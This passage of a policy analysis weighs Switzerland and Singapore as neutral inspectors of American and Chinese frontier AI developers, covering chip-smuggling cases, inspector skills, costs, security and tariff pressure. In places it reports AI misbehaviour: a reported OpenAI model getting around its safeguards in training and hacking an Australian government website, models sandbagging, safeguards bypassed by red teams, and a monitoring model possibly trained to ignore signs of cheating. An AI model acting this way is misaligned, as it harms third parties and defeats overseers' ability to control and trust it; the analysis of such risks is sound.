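The evidence that Singapore monitored the trade poorly is stronger. If the allegations are true, the Aperia executives deceived three suppliers for 15 months, and Aperia resold 917 servers before anyone stopped it. A tip-off exposed the scheme, so routine customs checks apparently had not detected it.

Megaspeed also reportedly kept buying chips while both governments were investigating it. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Yet American media have reported that Megaspeed bought more than US$800 million worth of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026, according to Infobae's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026). Washington bears much of the blame, because it could have blacklisted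 Megaspeed in 2025 but waited until November 2026.

Singapore's officials have two good excuses. Wong said that some of Megaspeed's chips only passed through Singapore on their way to other countries, which limits what his officials can investigate. Shanmugam had made a similar point about the Aperia servers in 2025, saying that Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders". The second excuse is that customs officers were not trying to find out who would use each server, because no Singaporean law required them to enforce American rules.

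An inspector under an AI agreement would have that duty, and would have legal access to the buildings where the chips are. Singapore's failure to notice 917 servers in a busy port is therefore weak evidence that its inspectors would miss them when counting servers in a data centre. It is better evidence of how well they could track supply chains, because they would again be dealing with goods that cross several borders under false paperwork. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland could do that tracking alone.

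### Did the cases teach Singapore to trace chips?

Supporters of Singapore could argue that its police now know more about chip smuggling than police in almost any other small country. They linked 917 servers to 41 deals and traced the alleged profits to personal bank accounts and a house. An AI inspectorate would need people with these skills when chips go missing from a declared site.

But the police have mostly followed documents and money, and have not publicly established where the chips went. In November 2026, Wong said his government was still working with the Americans to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips. The department that investigated Aperia specialises in financial crime. Its work on the case doesn't show that Singapore can tell whether a chip is genuine, whether someone has tampered with it or what it has computed.

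Singapore's most useful lesson may be that an investigator can do little without a right to foreign records. Singapore asked a friendly government for help and, in Wong's words, "not all of it was forthcoming". If the United States withheld records from Singapore when both wanted to catch smugglers, an inspectorate can't rely on goodwill when it is checking the United States itself. An agreement would have to require Nvidia, the server makers and their Chinese competitors to give inspectors serial numbers and delivery records directly.

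### How Washington and Beijing might read the cases

An American official could see Singapore as a good partner because it prosecutes smugglers, lets US agents check a company on its soil and is now helping Washington enforce its own rules. But a sceptic would notice that Singapore charged people with lying to Dell rather than with supplying chips to a US rival, and that it let Huang leave while the United States was still investigating her company. The prosecutions evidently did not settle American doubts. The Commerce Department still listed Singapore among five high-risk countries in its chip rule of 16 November, and a week later it blacklisted Megaspeed and two other companies there.

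The decision not to charge Huang can also count in Singapore's favour, though it will not reassure Americans who think she was a spy. The police knew that the United States was interested in her company, but they found too little evidence to charge her. Inspectors would need to show the same restraint if Washington were sure that China was cheating but the chip count didn't support it.

The Chinese government could accept the Aperia case as ordinary policing. At least three of the five individual defendants are Singaporean, the charge is fraud, and Singapore has said publicly that it doesn't enforce American export controls. Chinese officials could cite that policy as a reason to trust Singapore more than they trust America's formal allies.

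They could also point out that both investigations concern chips that may have gone to China, and that Singapore has not pursued goods that evade Chinese controls as vigorously. Shanmugam's promise covers all trading partners, so a prosecution over smuggled Chinese minerals, for example, would be strong evidence that Singapore means it.

The visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 would probably worry Beijing more than the prosecutions. Singaporean officers accompanied American agents to the company, which was suspected of supplying Chinese customers. Wong now wants a lasting arrangement for American enforcement but has not explained what it would allow. If it gave American agents regular access to company records in Singapore, China would want to know whether they could also see Singaporean inspectors' notes from Chinese data centres.

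## Whether they have the people, computers and security for the work

A Singaporean inspector has to understand what she is looking at in the data centre before the security of her notes becomes a concern. No government has yet inspected another country's frontier AI developers, so there is no trained team to copy. Inspection tasks also require quite different skills.

| Task | What the inspectors must be able to do |
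|---|---|
| Counting chips | Find their way around a data centre, read serial numbers and recognise a relabelled chip |
| Checking a training run | Judge whether the logs, power use and chip-hours fit the run that the developer declared |
| Testing a model | Write secret tests, get past the model's refusals and notice sandbagging |
| Working inside a developer | Read research code and logs, and know what to ask the engineers |
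| Investigating discrepancies | Trace chips through paperwork and examine hardware for tampering |

For every task, they must also keep what they learn from foreign intelligence services.

Counting chips is the least demanding task, partly because inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose China declares 100,000 chips at a site, and 1,000 of them are missing or fake. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random from the register and ask to see those chips, the chance that they miss every false entry is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ten data-centre technicians could probably do this in a few days.

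The tasks that involve training runs and research logs need people who have done similar work. Someone who has never run a large training job can't easily tell whether a nine-day gap in a log is suspicious or was caused by a network failure.

### The British standard

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best existing benchmark for a capable public body. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the British government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor included the money in his budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

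The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what the British institute's funding pays for. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. It has also tested whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

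Britain's AI Security Institute tests Chinese models too. In 2026, it measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. It didn't need Beijing's permission because both are open-weight models, which anyone can download. A Swiss or Singaporean team could practise on them in the same way.

Practising on the best American models is harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using them, and that the British institute had only recently resumed its tests when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in October. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. Germany, which is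 planning an institute like Britain's, had no access to Mythos at first, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. An inspection agreement would presumably guarantee access, but the inspectors ought to have had years of practice by then.

The British institute is a less useful standard for the other tasks. It has no power to regulate, and The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so companies may tell it something, but it has not publicly shown that it can find a forbidden project in a developer's logs. In the same October speech, Narayan said the UK could draw on its history of chip design to build skills in AI verification, so even the best-funded public body in the field is still at an early stage with hardware.

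The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets only about US$10 million this year, so money alone would not keep a small rich country from matching it.

### Switzerland's researchers and its supercomputer

Switzerland has strong universities but no public institute that tests frontier models. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich (ETH Zurich) and Lausanne (EPFL) launched the Swiss AI Initiative in 2023 to develop large models, according to the government page *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (About Switzerland, 2026). They use Alps, a supercomputer in the canton of Ticino with about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip includes a processor of the same generation as the H100.

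Their best-known product, Apertus, came out in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is about six times the limit in the strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, so training Switzerland's own model would have violated that agreement.

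This is probably the best evidence that Switzerland has people who could check a training run. They have dealt with failing chips, interrupted runs and log files from thousands of processors. But the largest American runs probably use at least a hundred times as much computing power, and involve methods that developers don't publish. A Swiss engineer would recognise most of what she saw at OpenAI, but might miss a new technique that let a small run produce a far more capable model than its size suggested.

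Apertus is not a frontier model. When its makers released it, they claimed results close to the best among fully open models, which have public training data and code as well as public weights. That was a fair comparison for a public research project, but it left out the leading closed models, which have improved a great deal since. LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* found the model's baseline security modest and put it at 99% with guardrails in place. LatticeFlow is a Swiss company that sells such evaluations, so the 99% should be read with caution, but its work is a small sign that Switzerland has commercial testers.

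Swiss academics have also tested models built by others. In an earlier study, an EPFL team got past the safeguards of every leading model it tried, according to Swissinfo's *EPFL*.

Switzerland may be strongest in hardware. In 2025, ETH Zurich researchers showed how to defeat the protection that AMD's server processors give to sealed computing environments, known as trusted execution environments. An inspectorate would need this skill to decide whether such an environment can hide a developer's weights. In 2017, scientists at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal laboratory near Zurich, used X-rays to map wiring inside an Intel processor without taking it apart. The piece they mapped was only about a hundredth of a millimetre across, and a large AI chip covers around 800 square millimetres. Nobody could check a whole chip this way, but the method could help to examine a suspicious spot.

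### The institute that Andrey wants to expand

Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, wants to turn the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity into an AI testing body. The institute is known mostly for work on ordinary software. In 2025, it and Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tested the security of TYPO3, which runs websites, and QGIS, which makes maps. They found vulnerabilities in both, which the programs' volunteer maintainers fixed, according to NCSC's *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025). The government's annual cyber report, BACS's *Bericht zur Umsetzung der Nationalen Cyberstrategie 2025*, lists other technical tests by the institute.

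Finding a flaw in published code is useful training for examining an inspection device, where testers would also read code and look for ways to break in. It is less useful for testing a model, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and the tester has to work out whether the model is hiding an ability. The institute would need a new department for this, staffed by people who now work at the universities or for the AI companies in Zurich.

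Switzerland would also need a suitable place to run the tests. GenAI Zürich, a conference organiser, and the ICT4Peace Foundation collected 52 substantive submissions on the Geneva summit. Their *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) records complaints from a few respondents that Switzerland has no production-grade AI chips certified for private or regulated work. These complaints are not an official finding, but Alps does differ from an inspection laboratory in who can use it. Researchers from many institutions log in to Alps to study the climate, physics and biology, while a Chinese developer would want its code on a machine that nobody else could reach.

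Computing capacity is also a problem. Suppose a developer declares a run that used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Re-running 1% of it would take the laboratory 2.16 million chip-hours. The whole Alps supercomputer provides about 258,000 a day, so the check would occupy it for more than eight days. If twelve developers each had one such run a year, Alps would spend about 100 days on inspections. The real figure would be higher, because newer chips do more work per hour than those in Alps. Switzerland could check a small sample of the world's largest runs, but it would need to buy a separate machine to do so without interrupting its own research.

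The Swiss government could afford the machine, but it isn't spending freely. In September, the federal administration dropped some supporting measures from the strategy for its own use of AI because it lacked the funds, according to Hediger's *Bundesverwaltung priorisiert KI-Strategiemassnahmen*.

### Singapore's institute and its joint tests

Singapore already has the kind of institute that Andrey wants. In 2022, the government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million, and in 2024 it made the centre the country's AI safety institute. The New York Times counts Singapore and China, but not Switzerland, among seven countries with institutes similar to the British one.

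The Singaporean institute has helped to lead joint tests by an international network of such institutes. In one exercise, published in 2025, the institutes checked whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. They translated thousands of prompts into languages including Malay, Mandarin and Swahili. The prompts included requests for help with crimes and for private information about people. Another AI model marked the answers, and people reviewed its marks. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The automated marker was sometimes unreliable, so the institutes still needed human reviewers who spoke the language.

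A later exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the results are weak evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

These exercises are good preparation for an inspectorate in one respect, because institutes in different countries had to agree on the questions, the settings and what counted as a failure. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on the same things before either side would accept a test result. But anyone could download the models used in the exercises, and no developer was trying to mislead the testers. China was also not a founding member of the network, so Singapore has learned to agree on tests mainly with countries friendly to the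 United States.

Singapore's clearest advantage over Switzerland may be language. English and Mandarin are both official languages there, so it could send inspectors who read a Chinese developer's internal messages without a translator and interview its engineers in private. Swiss inspectors would need interpreters or translation software, and would probably miss clues in how an excuse was worded.

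Singapore has less experience of training large models from scratch. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The first ones were small and trained from scratch. Later ones adapt Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, since November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. This work has given Singapore's engineers practical knowledge of both American and Chinese models. But adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than making one, and the engineers don't see the experiments that failed during its development.

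Singapore has much less public computing capacity than Switzerland. The newest machine at its national supercomputing centre has a few hundred H100s, while Switzerland's Alps has more than 10,000 comparable chips. But Singapore has a large chip industry, and researchers at Nanyang have worked for years on recovering a chip's design from microscope images. The two countries may be closer in their ability to examine hardware than in computing capacity.

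### Thirty inspectors at every developer

Stationing thirty resident inspectors, as at Votkinsk, at each of six American and six Chinese developers would take 360 people. That is more than three times the number of technical staff at the British institute, or of OPCW inspectors worldwide. Keeping thirty at each site despite holidays and illness would require perhaps half as many again, or 540 in total.

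Inspectors with the skills to work on frontier AI could cost far more than weapons inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. At those rates, 360 inspectors would cost $29 million to $47 million a year, less than the British institute's £66 million (about $88 million). But a senior engineer who works on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, and paying 360 inspectors that much would cost from $180 million to over $1 billion a year.

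Many of the 360 inspectors would count chips, check seals or interview staff, which doesn't require frontier experience. If five of the thirty inspectors at each developer had that experience, those 60 engineers would cost $30 million at $500,000 each, and the other 300 inspectors would cost about $32 million at an average of $105,000. The total of $62 million is well within the British budget, and Switzerland or Singapore could afford it if it wanted to do the inspections.

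Finding the 60 engineers would be harder than paying them. The British institute shows that some people will accept less money. It caps pay at £145,000 (about US$195,000) for everyone but senior leaders, and The New York Times reports that many of its employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. Some called the job a "tour of duty". But they work in London, on the newest models, with colleagues they admire, and can return to industry afterwards.

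An inspector would have a worse deal. She might spend two years at a developer's office in Hangzhou, reading other people's research and doing none of her own. Afterwards, neither power would want her to take what she had learned to a competitor, so the agreement would probably have to bar her from frontier companies for several years, in a field where a year away is a long time. Few good engineers would agree to that for $500,000, let alone for an official's salary.

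How long inspectors should serve is also a difficult choice. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this already drives expertise away. In AI, the same limit would also send people who know American and Chinese secrets back to the job market after seven years. Keeping inspectors for life would avoid this, but their technical knowledge would go out of date.

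Zurich has many of the people a Swiss inspectorate would need, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened research offices there. But the inspectorate would have to compete with those companies for staff, and anyone it hired from them would have friends at an inspected company and perhaps shares in it. Inspectors would have to sell any such shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic when he became the first head of the British institute.

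### Borrowed people and borrowed models

Neutral states short of qualified staff could hire foreigners. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, says he is opening the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. A Swiss inspectorate could ask for twenty British testers and have a competent department within months.

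China would have good reasons to object if British officials did most of the testing, because it would in effect be admitting inspectors from an American ally. The UK signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the staff of its AI Security Institute come partly from British intelligence agencies. The institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which works closely with its American counterpart.

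The inspectorate could recruit individuals instead, but people with frontier experience are mostly American or Chinese, or work for American or Chinese companies. Even the British red team has an American leader. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so Washington would worry about any Chinese national who read an American developer's logs. Beijing would have much the same worry about Americans, whatever American law requires. If the inspectorate sent only Chinese staff to Chinese developers and only Americans to American ones, each country would be inspecting itself. If it did the reverse, the two countries would in effect be inspecting each other, even though the inspectors worked for a neutral body.

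Hiring engineers from countries such as India or Brazil is probably the best answer to the shortage, since they would draw fewer objections and ETH Zurich and EPFL already attract many of them. But it would take time, because most people from third countries who have trained frontier models did so at American companies, and Beijing might object to anyone who left those companies within the past few years. ETH Zurich also introduced stricter security checks in 2024 on applicants from several countries, including China, to comply with export controls. Chinese officials would certainly bring this up if the inspectorate relied on ETH Zurich for staff.

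AI agents that search the logs, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, might let five inspectors do the work of thirty. But the inspectorate would have to choose which model the agents use. A closed American model would normally run on its maker's servers, so using one to inspect a Chinese developer would send that developer's research logs to a competitor.

An open-weight model avoids this because inspectors can run it on a computer with no outside connection. The two that the British institute tested this year, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are good enough to be useful. But both are Chinese, and a developer could have trained its model to ignore certain signs of cheating. Nobody can yet rule this out by examining the weights. China would have the same suspicion about an American open-weight model.

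Inspectors could run one American and one Chinese model and have a person check whatever either model marked. If each model missed one violation in five and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in twenty-five. The actual share would be higher, because models learn from much the same text and have similar weaknesses, but a deliberate blind spot in one model would no longer be enough to hide a violation.

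Apertus could be a useful third reader. Both powers could examine its training data and code, which they can't do with most stronger models. It could search for the name of an undeclared cluster or for jobs above a certain size, but it would miss subtle violations. To find those, a neutral inspectorate would still depend on models made by the companies it was inspecting or by their rivals.

### Keeping what the inspectors learn

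American and Chinese intelligence services would both try to get an inspectorate's files, and few governments are confident they can keep such services out. LBC reports that Narayan thinks a breach of Britain's cyber defences is "likely, if not inevitable". Britain has far more experience of defending against these services than Switzerland or Singapore.

Russia has already shown how a state might target inspectors. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking its Wi-Fi network. The Dutch said the men had planned to go on to Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which Andrey holds up as a model for AI testing. They failed because Western intelligence services were watching them, so a neutral body that wanted similar protection would have to accept help from one side.

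The computers that an AI laboratory would rely on can also be hacked. In May 2020, the Swiss centre that now runs the Alps supercomputer shut off outside access during a wave of break-ins at European supercomputers. Some intruders used researchers' stolen logins, which is hard to prevent on a machine with thousands of legitimate users.

One of the two powers that Singapore would inspect may already have broken into its networks. In July 2025, Singapore's national security minister announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The American security company Mandiant links the group to China, though Singapore's government did not name a country and China denies involvement. Singapore deserves credit for finding the intrusion and disclosing it, but it did not keep the attackers out, and American developers would ask what they had taken before anyone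 noticed.

Switzerland's worst breach of trust involved Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and weakened its products. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of the foreign ownership since 1993. China was never a customer, but Chinese officials would know that Americans read the messages of governments that trusted Swiss equipment. The case is a strong reason to have both the United States and China take apart any inspection device that Switzerland certifies.

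A testing laboratory also has to contain the models it tests. Frontier models have hacked outside organisations, including governments, during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Straits Times reports that in a case that came to light in September, an OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government website with health statistics. If OpenAI can't always contain its own model, a new laboratory in Zug should not assume that it could. If a Chinese model escaped from a Swiss laboratory and attacked an American hospital, it would cause the kind of crisis between the two powers that the inspections were supposed to prevent.

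The safest approach is to take as few secrets home as possible. Inspectors could work in a guarded room at the developer's site, on computers that never leave it, and send home only an agreed form with a result and a reason. Switzerland or Singapore would then have very little to store, though inspectors would still remember what they had seen. But inspectors couldn't show a strange log entry to an expert at home, so each site would need more expertise of its own, which would worsen the shortage of engineers.

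### What each country could do now

Either country could count chips, because data-centre technicians are much easier to hire than AI researchers and random sampling keeps the teams small. With legal access and a register of chips to check against, a few dozen people could probably start within a year.

Switzerland looks like the better choice for examining hardware, with Singapore not far behind. Swiss researchers have broken the kind of protection that both powers would want to rely on, and they could examine devices sent to them in Switzerland. It is unclear whether they could find a flaw that an American or Chinese intelligence agency had spent years hiding. Each government could hide flaws in a few sample devices for the laboratory to look for, and the results of such a public trial would be better evidence than any list of publications.

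Singapore is ahead of Switzerland in testing models because it has an institute, some practice in joint tests and staff who speak English and Chinese. Switzerland has the researchers for such an institute but hasn't created one. Neither has shown that it can match the British in finding dangerous abilities in a new frontier model within days. With a budget similar to Britain's and regular access to the best models, either might be able to do so in two or three years.

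Checking training runs is possible on a small scale. The people who made Apertus could review a developer's chip-hours and re-run samples of its training, if Switzerland bought them a secure machine. They could not do this for twelve developers at once. Singapore would have to hire most of the people it needed.

Neither country could staff permanent teams inside the developers. Even the smaller version of the example needs 60 engineers with frontier experience who would live abroad and then stay out of the industry for years. A single team of six such engineers that moved between the twelve developers without warning would be more realistic. It could spend a month a year at each developer, which could cheat during the other eleven months but wouldn't know in advance when the team would arrive.

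Investigating discrepancies would take both Swiss and Singaporean skills. Singapore's police can trace chips through invoices and bank accounts, and Swiss laboratories could examine any that turned up. But if the missing chips were in an undeclared building in Inner Mongolia or Texas, the inspectors would probably learn of it from the other power's satellites, because neither Switzerland nor Singapore has comparable ones.

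## How either power could put pressure on the inspecting state

The inspecting state would have its own relations with both powers to protect. Switzerland and Singapore sell goods to the United States and China, invest in both, and buy American chips and weapons. Either power could use these ties to discourage a finding against it. Neither power has yet done this over AI inspection, so the evidence comes from disputes about other matters.

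### The American tariff on Switzerland

In August 2025, Donald Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, while the European Union and Japan had negotiated 15%. TRT World's *US cuts Swiss tariffs to 15% after Switzerland pledges $200B investment* reports that the tariff endangered entire sectors, notably watchmaking and industrial machinery, though medicines were exempt. Trump's main complaint was the American trade deficit with Switzerland, but in January 2026 he said he had raised the rate after a phone call with the Swiss president, who he said "rubbed me the wrong way". An unwelcome Swiss inspection report on an American AI developer could annoy him at least as much.

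Switzerland made concessions within about three months. The heads of six large Swiss companies, including Rolex, met Trump to ask for lower tariffs, and on 14 November the two governments announced an understanding that lowered the tariff to 15%. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), Switzerland intends to encourage at least $200 billion of investment in the United States over five years. When the US government applies its tariffs, it will judge for itself whether Switzerland has done enough.

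The section on economic security matters more for inspection. In it, the governments say they intend to "strengthen existing cooperation with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions". They also intend to cooperate on reviewing foreign investments for national security risks and to address "non-market policies of third countries", wording close to the San Francisco Declaration's.

Some of this cooperation began before the 39% tariff. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the American and Swiss sanctions authorities agreed on a memorandum in May 2025, and that Switzerland was already about to introduce a system for reviewing foreign investment. But Trump had announced a 31% tariff on Switzerland in April, so the country was already under pressure when the memorandum was agreed.

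The joint statement weakens Switzerland's advantage over Singapore. If Swiss inspectors found smuggled Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, Washington could remind Switzerland that it had promised closer cooperation on export controls. But the statement isn't legally binding, and it doesn't oblige Switzerland to adopt the American chip ban or hand over inspectors' notes.

The concessions did not settle the dispute. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency-powers law. Switzerland kept negotiating anyway because it wanted a legally binding deal, according to Reuters' *Switzerland Still Aiming for Legally Binding Trade Deal With US* (2026). In June, Washington proposed new tariffs over goods allegedly made with forced labour. Swiss goods would face a 12.5% tariff and EU goods 10%, according to Bloomberg's *Switzerland Still in Talks With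 US as Trump Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). Talks in Washington later that month brought no breakthrough, and the 12.5% tariff took effect in July.

On 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed raising the Swiss tariff to as much as 15%. This time it complained of industrial overproduction and accused Switzerland of, among other things, holding down the value of the franc, according to Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026). Switzerland rejects the accusations but assumes that the proposal respects the 15% ceiling agreed in 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes an alternative rate of 20%, which Washington could impose if it found Switzerland's commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings start on 25 January 2027.

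The United States has given three official reasons for tariffs on Switzerland in less than sixteen months. If it wanted to punish Switzerland for an AI report, it could easily cite another reason for tariffs without mentioning the report.

### The offer to Singapore

Running a trade deficit with the United States does not protect a country from American tariffs. In 2025, the United States sold Singapore $33 billion more in goods and services than it bought, and a free-trade agreement commits it to charging no tariffs on Singaporean goods. Yet since July 2026, about a third of Singapore's domestic exports to the United States have faced a 12.5% tariff, according to Xinhua's *One-third of Singapore domestic exports to U.S. subject to new 12.5 pct* (2026).

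In November, the US Trade Representative proposed raising the tariff on Singapore to as much as 20% from early 2027, or lowering it to 10% if Singapore signs a trade agreement that satisfies Washington. The Straits Times' *US leaves door open to lower Singapore tariff deal* reports that one American complaint is that Singapore encourages Chinese investment or fails to address it. So the United States is already using tariffs to influence Singapore's relations with China.

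The Straits Times' *Over $9 billion of S’pore goods affected by US tariffs* puts the affected exports at about S$9.4 billion. Raising the tariff from 12.5% to 20% would add about S$700 million a year in duties if trade stayed the same. Singapore could bear that modest amount, but its deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, expects "compromises" and "trade-offs" in any deal.

The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 provides for Malaysia to match some American economic-security restrictions on other countries. China told Malaysia it had grave concerns about the agreement. If Singapore accepted a similar clause in return for a 10% tariff, its claim to be a neutral inspector of American and Chinese AI would become much harder to defend.

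### Access to chips and models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for sales of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them with few limits. Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle group, where each country could normally import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

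That limit would have allowed Switzerland about five times as many chips as its Alps supercomputer contains. A testing laboratory with 5,000 chips would have used a tenth of that allowance. The rule did not single out or punish Switzerland, but it showed that long neutrality and good relations did not put a country in the most trusted group, and that a country's position could change with an American election.

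Washington can also cut off access to models, and much faster. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice.

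The order was legally novel. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks.

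A Swiss inspector working at Anthropic's San Francisco office would have counted as a foreign national under that order, so she would have lost access to the models she was there to inspect, without anyone expelling her or accusing Switzerland of anything. An inspection agreement would therefore need to explicitly exempt inspectors from US export controls, including any introduced later.

Close allies have the same problem. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute has since regained access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan, a British minister, is confident this access will last,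 but he also said that a country which relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The Center for Digital Trust at EPFL called the restrictions on American models one of two "shocks" of early 2026 that made Switzerland's dependence concrete. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme for its November conference, the center asks which treaties could stop a country from using access to AI for political leverage. An inspection agreement could be one of them, but only if the United States gave up some of its power over access.

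### What China has done

In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Terrex armoured vehicles belonging to Singapore's army. The vehicles were on a commercial ship, returning from an exercise in Taiwan. Singapore said that they were state property and therefore immune from seizure. China's foreign ministry told Singapore to respect the one-China principle, under which Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. Hong Kong released the vehicles in January 2017.

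Relations were already tense because Singapore had urged respect for international law after a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea that July. But Hong Kong treated the seizure as a matter of missing permits, and a court there later convicted the shipping company, so it is hard to prove that Beijing ordered the seizure. An inspecting state could face the same uncertainty if Chinese customs officers found problems with its exports soon after a difficult inspection.

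China has been more open about sanctions. When the EU imposed sanctions over Xinjiang in 2021, Beijing sanctioned European politicians, researchers and organisations within hours. In 2022, the Chinese ambassador to Switzerland told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that relations would suffer if Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions. The warning gave Switzerland a reason to hold back, though it may have had others.

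China also watches what other governments promise the United States. In April 2025, its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures against countries that made trade deals with Washington at China's expense. Singapore could lose whichever way its current negotiations go. Washington wants it to do something about Chinese investment, and Beijing may retaliate if it does.

### What each state could lose

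The trade figures below are rounded from national statistics for 2024 and cover both imports and exports of goods. They aren't fully comparable, partly because countries count gold and re-exported goods differently.

| Relationship | Goods trade | Investment | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and the US | US$88 billion | Swiss companies have invested more than US$300 billion in the US | Switzerland has ordered F-35 fighters and Patriot air-defence systems |
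| Switzerland and China | About US$40 billion | Far smaller than Swiss investment in the US | No major arms purchases |
| Singapore and the US | US$89 billion | The US is the largest foreign investor in Singapore | Singapore has ordered 20 F-35s and lets US forces use its bases |
| Singapore and China | About US$127 billion | Singapore has been China's largest source of new foreign investment since 2013 | Joint exercises, but no major arms purchases |

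Switzerland depends much more on the United States than on China, and the gap is widest in defence. In July 2025, Washington told Switzerland that its Patriot systems would arrive late because Ukraine needed them more. The delay showed how little Switzerland could do about a late delivery, although it was not a punishment. Fighter aircraft also need American spare parts and software for decades.

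Singapore's exposure is more evenly divided between the two powers. It trades more goods with China but relies on the United States for advanced weapons, and its pilots train there. China could badly hurt Singapore's companies, and the United States could weaken Singapore's air force as well as its trade.

### The weeks before a report comes out

Either power could threaten the inspecting state at any time, but threats are most useful after an inspected state learns of an adverse finding and before the finding becomes public. Before the inspection, nobody knows whether there will be anything to suppress. After publication, punishing the inspecting state can frighten future inspectors, but it can't make the finding secret again.

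Suppose Swiss inspectors find in early March that 3,000 chips are missing from a Chinese data centre. They send Beijing a draft report on 10 March so that it can correct errors, and plan to publish on 10 April. In the meantime, Beijing can ask the Swiss government to change the report and threaten to retaliate if it refuses. If the Swiss give in, China loses almost nothing, because it doesn't have to carry out the threat. The United States could do the same over a finding against an American developer.

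The threatened cost could far exceed the inspectorate's own budget. If CHF 20 billion of Swiss exports faced a tariff of 39% instead of 15%, the extra duties would come to CHF 4.8 billion a year, about a hundred times the $62 million annual cost of the smaller team of resident inspectors in the earlier example.

The Swiss government could satisfy Beijing without suppressing the report, by making requests that might sound like ordinary caution. It could ask the inspectors to write that they "could not account for" the chips, rather than that China had removed them. It could also ask for another three months of checks, which would be long enough for China to finish a 90-day training run.

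The United States would not need to threaten Singapore to put pressure on it. If a report on an American developer were due in January 2027, Singapore would be writing it while negotiating with Washington over whether its tariff should be 10% or 20%. Its ministers would understand that a critical report could lead to the higher rate.

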